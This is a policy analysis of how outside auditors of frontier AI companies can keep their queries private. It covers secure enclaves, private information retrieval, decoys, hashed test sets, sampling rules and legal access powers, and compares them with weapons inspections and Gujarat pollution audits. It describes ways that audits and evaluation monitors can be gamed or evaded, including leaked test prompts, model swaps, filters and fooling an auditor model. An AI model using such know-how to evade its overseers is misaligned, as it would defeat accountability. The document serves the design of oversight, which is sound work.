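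5. If it withholds anything, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion another way. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to conceal a violation.
6. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the accused state agrees to more. The inspectors' report must assess how much access they received and whether it was enough for them to do their job. The accused state can ask for confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons to stay out of circulation, but the treaty organisation's staff decide.

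The accused state can learn where the inspectors are going five days before it has to let them in, and it also sees their plan. Managed access therefore does little to keep the inspectors' questions private. Its main strength is that the state must offer an alternative to whatever it withholds. If a company refused to show an auditor its customers' conversations, a similar rule might require it to count the harmful ones while the auditor watched.

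Choosing which buildings to enter also gives inspectors some protection, because the accused state can't prepare only those buildings. But a random choice of a few buildings can easily miss the one that matters.

### Where the comparison with companies fails

UNMOVIC warns against treating Iraq as a model for other inspections. The Security Council imposed its terms at the end of a war, and sanctions and the threat of force backed the inspectors' authority to go anywhere at any time. METR and Apollo enter AI companies under agreements, so they can't arrive at an office unannounced and demand to see a server.

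Iraq also had to prove that it had disarmed, while an AI company usually has no such duty to prove that its models are safe or its records complete. If the company refuses a request, an auditor can report the refusal, but she should be even more careful than inspectors in Iraq about treating it as an admission. The company may be protecting a customer or a trade secret.

An AI company's employees have less to fear than Iraqi scientists did. An engineer who talks to an auditor may lose her job, but she can hire a lawyer or work elsewhere. Employees may still avoid auditors, as the dismissals at OpenAI suggest, but a company could do much more to reassure them than inspectors could do to reassure scientists in Baghdad.

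In other ways, the weapons inspectors had an easier task. A chemical weapons programme needs buildings and tonnes of supplies, and it can leave traces for years. UNSCOM found signs of VX on equipment in 1997, six years after Iraq said it had destroyed its stocks. An AI company can delete a model or a set of logs in minutes, or send files over a network without a guard at the site seeing them leave. Inspectors in Iraq could also draw on satellite images, defectors and foreign suppliers, while an AI auditor may have only the evidence the company gives her.

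## Technical ways to keep the auditor's questions private

Unlike the weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could keep their plans on their own equipment and encrypt their messages, an AI auditor usually has to submit her questions to the company's computers. Ordinary encryption doesn't hide the questions from the company, because its computers normally have to decrypt them before answering. Computer scientists have found several ways around this, but few have been tried at an AI company.

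### The case for mutual privacy

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that outsiders can't evaluate a closed AI model effectively unless both sides can keep their secrets. They define the problem with sets. P_M is what the company wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs to know. If the two overlap, there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information, P_E, also overlaps with what the company needs to know, R_M.

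Model weights are a typical example of the first overlap. The second is less obvious, since a company seldom needs to read an evaluator's tests for their own sake, but it may want to check that she is keeping within the agreed limits and protecting what it has shown her. The easiest way to check is to watch her work.

If a test's prompts leak into a model's training data, even by accident, the model can do well because it has seen them before, and the test may no longer measure anything useful. Some tests, such as those on cyberattacks, also contain dangerous information. The scoring method may be worth hiding too. Suppose an evaluator scores a bank's fraud detector only on the share of frauds it catches. A company that knows this can get a perfect score by making the detector flag every payment, even though that would make the detector useless.

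Because of the risk of leaks, the makers of ARC-AGI, a collection of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private puzzles off OpenAI's servers.

Bucknall and colleagues consider the objection that secret tests escape public scrutiny. They suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open about tests on less sensitive subjects. They also consider the objection that a company can help an evaluator more if it knows the evaluator's methods. Anthropic made this point after METR audited one of its models. When Anthropic's staff read the final report, they realised that they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods.

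Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can offer more access and information without watching the tests, and that independence may be worth some duplicated work. Their argument is convincing for a fixed set of prompts, but less so for an investigation of unfamiliar records, such as the OpenAI investigation.

### Copying everything

An auditor who has a full copy of the company's records can search it in her own office, and the company learns only what she asked it to copy. The main drawback is that the company has to hand over everything, including material the auditor would never have looked at. Size is seldom the main obstacle, since 200 terabytes takes about two days to transfer at 10 gigabits a second.

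Companies have been willing to give auditors copies of some records, but not of their best models. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood a full copy of the agents' message board. But Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has been given a frontier model's unprotected weights so that a test could stay secret (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

A full copy also does much less to keep the auditor's questions private if she analyses it with the company's own AI models. The investigators at OpenAI did this with the message board, so the company received their instructions for reading it. An auditor could avoid this by running an open-weight model on her own machines. The model might be weaker, and she would need a lot of hardware to work as fast as those investigators did.

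### Private information retrieval

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch a record from a database without the owner learning which record it was. Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich, Eyal Kushilevitz and Madhu Sudan introduced the idea in 1995. They also proved that perfect secrecy with a single server requires at least as much communication as sending the whole database.

The proof uses a database of n one-bit records. Perfect secrecy means that the auditor's message reveals nothing about which record she wants, so any message she might send for record 5 is also one she might send for record 800. The server's reply to that message must therefore let her recover any record. A reply that contains enough information to recover all n bits must be at least n bits long.

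Using two servers, each with a copy of the records, is much more efficient, provided they don't share the auditor's requests. The auditor picks a random set of record numbers and asks the first server for the sum of those records. She then asks the second server for the sum of the same set with record 5 added, or removed if it was already there. The difference between the two answers gives her record 5, but each server sees only a random set of record numbers. When the records are as long as transcripts, this avoids nearly all the copying. A company that ran both servers could compare the requests and identify record 5, so someone else would have to hold the second copy.

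With one server, the auditor can accept secrecy that depends on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve, as most encryption does. Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky showed in 1997 that this weaker secrecy lets the auditor query a database privately while transferring less data than a full copy would require. One method uses encryption that lets the server add encrypted numbers, and multiply them by ordinary ones, without decrypting them.

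Suppose the company arranges a million records in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The auditor sends 1,000 encrypted numbers, one for each column. The number for the column she wants is 1 and the others are 0, but the company can't tell which is which. In each row, the server multiplies every record by the number for its column and adds the results, which leaves an encrypted copy of the record in her column. She receives 1,000 of these, one from each row, and decrypts the one she needs. The two sides exchange 2,000 encrypted items instead of a million records.

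The server still has to process all million records for every request, because skipping one would reveal that the auditor didn't want it. The company can also see when she makes requests and how many she makes. A more serious limitation for an investigator is that she must already know the position of the record she wants. An auditor with an index of transcripts could use this method to hide which agent interests her, but she couldn't use it to search for any sign that a manager ignored a warning. No published audit of a frontier AI company appears to have used private information retrieval.

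### Decoys

An auditor can hide a real request among decoys without any special technology. If she mixes it with ten equally plausible decoys, the company has a 1 in 11 chance of guessing which request she cares about.

This protection weakens quickly when she returns to the subject. Suppose she asks about it three times, each time with a fresh set of ten decoys drawn at random from 999 other subjects. The chance that any decoy appears in all three batches is about 1 in 1,000, so the company can be nearly certain that the subject in all three is the real one. She could keep the same ten decoys throughout, but she would then need believable follow-up questions about all eleven subjects. The company would also have to answer 11 times as many requests, which is a lot of work if an employee has to find each document.

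Decoys are also rarely as plausible as the real subject. If there are ten decoys and the company thinks the real subject is five times as likely to interest the auditor as any one of them, its chance of guessing correctly rises from 1 in 11 to 1 in 3. A company with something to hide may not need to guess. If it knows its managers overruled the safety team and sees that decision among the eleven subjects, it can prepare for questions about the decision whether or not it is the auditor's real subject.

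Decoy questions may mainly help an auditor overcome her own caution, since they let her ask an awkward question without openly accusing anyone. There seems to be no published example of their use in an audit of a frontier model.

### How a secure enclave works

The auditor and the company could give their secrets to a neutral person who runs the test and reports the result. Bucknall and colleagues suggest this, but warn that companies may not want to give up that much control, and both sides would have to trust the person. A secure enclave, which is an isolated part of a processor, does a similar job.

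1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. The owner of the machine can't read the numbers.
2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the auditor has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Engineers call the signed report a remote attestation. Unlike OpenAI's attestations to METR, it comes from a chip instead of the company's staff.
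3. The auditor and the company each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, either side can rebuild it and work out the correct hash for itself.
4. The company encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts her prompts so that only this enclave can read them. The enclave also encrypts its working memory, so an engineer who inspects the machine sees only scrambled data.
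5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

Remote attestation shows which software is running, but somebody still has to decide whether that software is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins. An administrator could wait until everyone had checked the hashes, then log in and change the code.

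Both sides therefore want to read all the code, but a company may not want to reveal how it runs its model, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how she grades the answers. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and contain nothing that could send data out of the enclave.

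### Enclave trials from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for the real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Computation took only 71 seconds of that. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2, but a company would want to hide the architecture of a new model.

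In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and used it to test an open-weight Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They used an ordinary processor because Amazon's enclaves didn't support graphics processors, the chips that normally run AI models.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens a second | Score on a general-knowledge test |
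|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor without enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor without enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as running it on the graphics processor. Most of the increase came from using an ordinary processor. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, mostly because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times seems to leave out the enclave's own cost. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which probably explains part of the lower score.

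Graphics processors with their own enclaves have since removed most of this slowdown. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98 per cent of normal speed on the company's recent chips, although NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a company's secret model. It used an NVIDIA enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no AI model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

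In a double-blind evaluation of Gemini, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that only AVERI decrypted and graded the results, and that it then gave Google a confidential report. The trial showed that the method works, but nobody published a safety score, so the public learned nothing about Gemini's safety.

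### How much AVERI had to trust Google

An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. But in this trial the cloud provider was also the company being audited. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, disclose three weaknesses. The evaluators couldn't inspect all the code, because rewriting Gemini to use only public components would have taken too much work. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. And Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report.

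AVERI went ahead knowing that it couldn't inspect some of the code, which was reasonable for a first trial. The enclave probably made it much less likely that the prompts would leak into training data by accident. It offered less protection against a company determined to cheat, because that company would have controlled some of the evidence used to rule out cheating. Using an independent verification service and a different cloud provider would improve the setup.

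Even a perfect enclave leaks some information. Google knew which benchmark AVERI was using, and could probably tell how long the test ran. The result may reveal more if it includes a score for every category of harm, which would show the company what to work on before the next test. An average score reveals little about the prompts. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from enclave hardware, for example by measuring how long operations take. Running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make the result harder to fake, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that any one faulty enclave could then leak the secrets.

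It is also unclear how well the method would work on a company's largest models. Flash Lite, which Google described as the fastest and cheapest of its Gemini 2.5 models, fitted on a single graphics processor. Larger models need many processors, and the encryption has to cover the connections between them. NVIDIA supports this for up to eight of its recent chips, but Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need whole clusters.

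They think legal agreements and code review currently take more effort than the computing. They hope checking an enclave will eventually be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on privacy-preserving evaluations and hopes to use the results in voluntary standards.

### An auditor in a box

An enclave could also run a language model that reads the company's records and answers questions about them. The model might read every internal message from June and release only a yes or no answer on whether a manager had overruled the safety team. The human auditor wouldn't see any of the messages, and the one-word limit would also restrict what a faulty or malicious model could reveal.

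In the simplest version, both sides read and approve the question beforehand. This protects the company's records but reveals what the auditor suspects. The two sides could instead publish an agreed scope, and the model could check that each secret question fell within it before answering. The company would then know that the questions were within scope, but not what they were.

The model will sometimes be wrong, and a one-word answer makes its errors hard to notice. The company would have strong reason to appeal a false finding of misconduct, and could submit more evidence to the enclave. But if the model wrongly reports that nothing happened, the company has no reason to complain and the auditor has no reason to doubt the answer. Errors in the company's favor would therefore tend to go uncorrected, which makes a clean result less reliable than an adverse one.

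A dishonest company could also try to cause such errors. If both sides use an open-weight model so that they can inspect it, the company can practise on its own copy until it finds wording that makes the model overlook a document. As a precaution, a second model can supervise the first. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a prototype in which the supervising model comes from a different vendor than the models it monitors. One of its tests used 250 documents, far fewer than an AI company's staff write in a day. No frontier AI company is yet known to have let outsiders examine its internal records this way.

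### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. In an AI audit, the company would first publish a commitment to its model, a kind of hash that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It would then answer each of the auditor's prompts and attach a proof that the committed model produced the answer. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights.

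This protects the company's secrets but not the auditor's. Bucknall and colleagues note that two proposals from 2024 assume that the company can see the whole audit. The auditor may therefore still avoid a revealing question. But the commitment limits how the company can use what it sees. If the company adds a filter after seeing the prompts, the filtered answers no longer match the committed model and the proofs fail.

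Schnabl and colleagues describe one of the 2024 methods as orders of magnitude slower, which probably rules it out for frontier models at present.

### Hashed test sets

Hashes can protect part of a test with very little effort. In 2023 Paul Bricman proposed "hashmarks", tests that publish the questions but only a hash of each correct answer. A company can hash its model's answers and count the matches without learning the correct answers to questions the model got wrong. This is useful if a correct answer would help somebody make a weapon. But anyone can read the questions, so hashmarks don't hide what the evaluator is interested in.

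The answers aren't completely safe either. If the answer is one of 100,000 chemicals and each hash takes a second to compute, a single computer can try them all in about 28 hours. The method also works only for answers with an exact wording, so it can't grade an essay or a conversation.

An auditor can also use a hash to prove that she didn't change her test. Before she starts, she publishes a hash of all her prompts combined with a long random number. Afterwards she shows the prompts and the number to a referee, who can confirm that she didn't drop any prompts that produced inconvenient results. The random number stops the company from checking its guesses about the prompts against the hash. But the company can read the prompts once she sends them to an ordinary company server.

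### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a company promises not to keep the prompts it receives or the answers it gives. This is cheap and easy to arrange, and AI companies already offer it to some customers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that zero-logging protocols and strict contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential".

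They may be right, but they work for Google, and evaluators have no good way to confirm it because asking to see a log can't prove that it doesn't exist. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues doubted that anyone could verify such a promise and were unsure whether companies applied it to outside evaluations.

The promise also covers only storage. The company's server still has to process each prompt, and software could change the answer before deleting the record. A promise never to create a log is safer than a promise to delete one later, because a court can order the company to keep an existing log, as one did with OpenAI's ChatGPT logs.

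Still, a written promise gives the auditor something to enforce, and it makes an honest company less likely to train on her prompts by accident. But without records, the company will have more trouble noticing a user who spreads a dangerous request over many harmless-looking prompts.

### Wrong models, missing records and unknown questions

All of these methods can work as designed even when they are applied to the wrong material. An enclave can show that a test ran on a model with a particular hash, but not that customers use the same model. Bucknall and colleagues think companies may be tempted to swap versions, because the most profitable model may not be the one that does best in a safety test.

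Schnabl and colleagues propose a way to detect whether a company has swapped the audited model for another. Their enclave publishes the model's hash with its audit score, and customers' prompts later go to another enclave that runs only a model with the same hash. Each customer receives signed evidence that the audited model produced the answer. But the company would have to serve its customers from enclaves all the time, which is a much larger commitment than using one for an audit.

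Private searches can't find records that the company left out of the data it provided. The investigators at OpenAI obtained most of the transcripts missing from their first set by telling the company that the set was incomplete.

Privacy also makes it harder for an auditor to change direction. In the enclave trials, both sides had to approve the code before it ran. At the 2024 pilot's pace of 28 minutes per approved test, an auditor with 20 follow-up questions would need more than nine hours of meetings. She could ask for advance approval of a broad set of searches, but she would have to know roughly what she was looking for.

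An auditor often doesn't know what data to ask for. The academics at Meta missed a usable dataset because they didn't know it existed, and a more private way of requesting data wouldn't have helped them. An auditor who wants an engineer to tell her what she has overlooked has to explain at least some of what she is trying to find out, but she can put off that conversation until she has finished the searches she most wants to keep private.

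## Rules on presence, interviews, selection and publication

When software can't hide an auditor's questions, a contract or a law can still limit who sees them and what the company may do with them. AI companies may instead be moving toward observing auditors more closely. In October 2026, companies and evaluators were discussing whether company employees should observe embedded teams as they work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals.

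### Staff on call and logs kept for security

The engineer who helps an auditor could wait in another room until she calls him, which would limit what he sees. The company could choose him from a team outside the audit's scope and forbid him to tell managers what she asked.

Sometimes the only person who understands a database is on the team being audited. The auditor could ask him to explain the whole database on her first day, before she has a theory that her questions could reveal. She would still have to go back to him if she later found something he hadn't explained.

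Observers are also a poor safeguard against leaks, because they can't make evaluators forget what they have read. Reuters reported that the talks also covered a ban on evaluators working inside two AI companies at once, which would address leaks directly without anyone having to watch the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. Such rules would shrink an already small pool of qualified people, but if they applied to individuals rather than whole organisations, an organisation like METR could still send different teams to different companies.

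The company will probably want a log of the auditor's searches in case someone steals data. The contract could let the company's security team hold the log and set an alarm for bulk copying, but bar everyone under audit from reading it. The system would record each time somebody opened the log, and the auditor would receive that record at the end of the audit. If the auditor is investigating the security team, an outside firm could hold the log instead.

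She couldn't be certain that the company had obeyed, since an administrator might copy the log without leaving a trace. But companies already enforce similar rules on their own staff. OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI could also treat an auditor's search log as sensitive information. A manager who wanted to read the log would then have to get someone to break a written rule, and that person could later report it.

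### Private interviews and protection for staff

A company that chooses the interviewees or sits in on the interviews can influence what the auditor hears, so the obvious rule is that she chooses whom to interview and meets them alone. But if she interviews only one engineer and then publishes a damaging fact, the company will know who told her. Interviewing everyone on a 12-person team would hide the source better, but it would take up more of the staff's time.

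Some Iraqi scientists wanted a witness or a tape recorder so they could prove what they had said. An employee of an AI company might want the same, and could bring a lawyer or colleague of her choice.

Interviewing employees in private doesn't help if they fear what will happen afterwards. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the three people OpenAI dismissed, told CNBC they believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed his account, but employees with these fears would avoid private interviews as well as open ones.

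California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some of these employees. It forbids a developer to punish staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It covers reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside auditors, so an engineer who warned an embedded evaluator would have to look for protection elsewhere.

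Legislators could add auditors to the list. Without a change in the law, a company could promise in the audit contract not to discipline anyone for answering a question within the audit's scope. The auditor would still have to keep the company's secrets.

The contract could also let the auditor publish an employee's account as unconfirmed, with the company's denial beside it. Apollo's terms at OpenAI don't allow this.

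### Samples drawn by the auditor

If the company picks the records, the auditor may report truthfully on an unusually clean selection. To prevent this, the company could give her a list of every record in scope, with its date and size, and let her draw her own sample. She might take every unusually long transcript and a random tenth of the rest. The company would learn little about her suspicions from that request. It should have to finalize the list before she draws the sample, so that it can't leave out the records she has chosen.

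The list may be incomplete, so she needs a second source to check it against. METR's investigators had the agents' message board, and she might use customer complaints. Suppose she collects 60 incidents from complaints and looks for each one on the company's list. If the company left out a random 5 per cent of all incidents, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 60 is missing from the list. If it left out 1 per cent, the chance is only 45 per cent.

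She should keep the 60 incidents to herself until she has the list. Even then, this check is better at catching carelessness than deliberate concealment, because a company that wanted to hide its worst incidents would probably still list the ones it knew customers had complained about.

### A full report lodged before redaction

A reader who sees only the published report can't tell whether the company corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing finding. The auditor could partly solve this by filing her complete report with an outside body before the company sees a draft. Some of her first findings will be wrong, so this copy should stay confidential, and she should add a note explaining each later correction.

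Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. Giving the board a copy helps when managers have kept something from the directors. But the board is part of the company under audit, so a regulator is better placed to judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid a finding.

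A person who knew about past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

A published statement of cuts would help readers who can't see the full report. It could give each cut's location and category, and whether the auditor agreed with it. It could also list the requests for data or interviews that the company refused. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, which is less informative. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. A new evaluator would want her contract to guarantee the right to publish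 the statement of cuts, because the company could otherwise refuse to approve the statement too.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, already has a version of this rule. It requires the largest platforms to publish reports of their annual independent audits. A platform may remove confidential information, but it must then send regulators the complete report and its reasons for the removal. But regulators receive only the finished report, so they can't see what the auditor changed in earlier drafts.

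### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from a two-year trial involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Yet a plant could reportedly buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

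The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
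4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

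Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that figure by about 80 per cent. The table uses the paper's estimates to show what this meant for someone reading an audit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
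| Minimum share of auditors' "within the limit" readings that were false | 34% | 8% |

The last row is a minimum because it assumes that auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty. The re-checks also took place on different days from the audits, so some disagreement was inevitable. Still, a clean reading was much more reliable under the new system.

The improvement doesn't seem to have come from recruiting more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues found that firms working under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one.

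Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also strongly affected the average, and when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

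### How far the Gujarat results apply to observation

The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers hadn't randomised their introduction.

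None of the four changes concerned who could watch the auditor. Under both systems, auditors arranged their visits in advance and only the re-checks were unannounced, so a plant could run its filters or burn less fuel on the day of an audit. The researchers thought plants in the new system might have done this more, since they had more to fear from honest reporting.

The trial therefore supports remedies for payment and choice of auditor more directly than remedies for observation. But it does suggest that unannounced re-checks are worth trying at AI companies. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests through an ordinary customer account, on dates the company doesn't know. If the auditor had falsified the results of five tests, the second evaluator would have a 67 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. The second evaluator might also discover a filter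 that the company had added only to the auditor's account.

But someone else can check a pollution reading by taking another measurement. If an auditor of an AI company avoids a revealing search, there is no result to re-check, and if the company uses a model only internally, outsiders have no customer accounts through which to test it.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI, because so few organisations can do the work. Central payment may be easier. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This would copy Gujarat's central payment, but if each company still chose its evaluator, the evaluator would still have a reason to please it.

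### Current proposals on observation

AI evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported in September, and the companies have more power than the evaluators. Some of the people best placed to write such rules also need the companies' cooperation. Conrad Stosz, for instance, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, and leads governance work at Transluce, which OpenAI chose as one of its four assessors.

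That paper addresses observation more directly than most proposals, since it asks companies not to view an auditor's test inputs without consent. Brundage and colleagues also want to protect audit criteria from gaming, and propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. When material is too sensitive to share directly, they suggest having an AI system summarise it for the auditors. If the company controlled that system, it could influence what the auditors learn.

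They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies. It could revoke the accreditation of auditors who fall short. Such a body could make a closed query log a condition of every accredited audit, so individual evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate for one.

The demand about business ties in the researchers' open letter of September 2026 wouldn't affect who can read an evaluator's searches.

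Goyal and colleagues examine how auditors can trade model access, data and computing power against one another. Their experiments don't vary whether the company can see the auditor's queries, but one result suggests a way to reduce supervision. In their tests on large language models, most of the benefit of seeing inside the model came from the internal layer nearest the output. A lie detector scored 0.92 when trained on 100 transcripts with that layer, 0.90 when trained on 3,000 transcripts without it, and 0.98 when trained on 3,000 transcripts with it. Guessing scores 0.5.

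For a task like this, a company could export one layer's activity and let the auditor analyse it in her own office. This would give her considerable privacy with little loss of accuracy. But the result may not hold for other tasks, or even for new kinds of lies.

### What the law can compel

The main European provisions differ in whom they let in and in how much the company can learn about the questions.

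| Provision | Who can compel access | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts | The purpose of the request and the reasons for it; also the prompts, if the experts use the company's own API |
| DSA inspections | The Commission can enter a large platform's premises, copy records and question staff | Which records the officials copy and what they ask; not the searches they later run on their own copies |
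| DSA researcher access | Approved researchers can get data through a national regulator | Which data they want; how much more depends on where they analyse it |
| DSA annual audits | The platform must give its auditor data, access to premises and answers to questions | Whatever the auditor asks |

The Commission can fine a company that refuses access under Article 92 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the article doesn't forbid the company to log or read the prompts. It leaves the detailed arrangements to further rules, which the Commission could use to limit logging.

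The DSA's inspection power comes closer to what an auditor needs because officials can take copies away. But the act covers very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An AI developer isn't covered merely because it has trained a powerful model.

Under the researcher scheme, a platform can object that a request threatens its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data or other data that would suffice. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention benefit from a similar rule. Platforms must also publish an overview of the data that researchers can request. With such an overview, the academics at Meta might not have missed the network data.

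In the DSA's annual audits, as in Gujarat's old system, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids platforms to hamper or unduly influence the audit. A regulator could argue that using the query log to prepare for the auditor's findings breaks this rule, but the act doesn't mention query logs.

American law does less for outside auditors. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to let any in. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face didn't have to be reported under SB 53, because the law's duty to report serious incidents covers only certain grave harms from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

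In September 2026 California also enacted SB 1119, a law on companion chatbots and children's safety. Goyal and colleagues cite it as part of a trend towards compulsory audits and related assessments. The law covers only one type of product, so it wouldn't give an auditor a general right to investigate a frontier AI company. Goyal and colleagues also mention the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would impose audit requirements on such companies.

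The White House accord that six companies signed in September includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, so an evaluator can't use it to demand access.

### Secrecy, cost and voluntary access

The companies accept that outside assessment is useful, but they want to decide when and how it happens. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" assessments that companies use "where appropriate" to confirm their own results or add expertise. That is a more modest role than investigating whether managers ignored a warning.

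The rules can reasonably vary with the type of work. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of dangerous capabilities, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on tasks from their field. A reviewer of OpenAI's methods has little reason to hide her questions because she has no secret test to leak, while an evaluator who tests for dangerous capabilities has much more to protect.

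The companies' worry about leaks applies mainly when the auditor draws her own samples or holds private interviews, because she may then get material that a company would have held back.

Following these rules also takes time and money. Staff have to compile lists of records, attend interviews and wait for calls, and the few engineers who understand a system are usually busy. Honest auditing cost more in Gujarat too, where the new audit fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying.

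A more serious objection is that a company facing strict terms may invite nobody, which METR's investigators worried about at OpenAI. An evaluator negotiating alone might therefore do best to start with the terms that burden the company least, such as a closed log and a published statement of what was cut. A company would find it awkward to explain refusing them.

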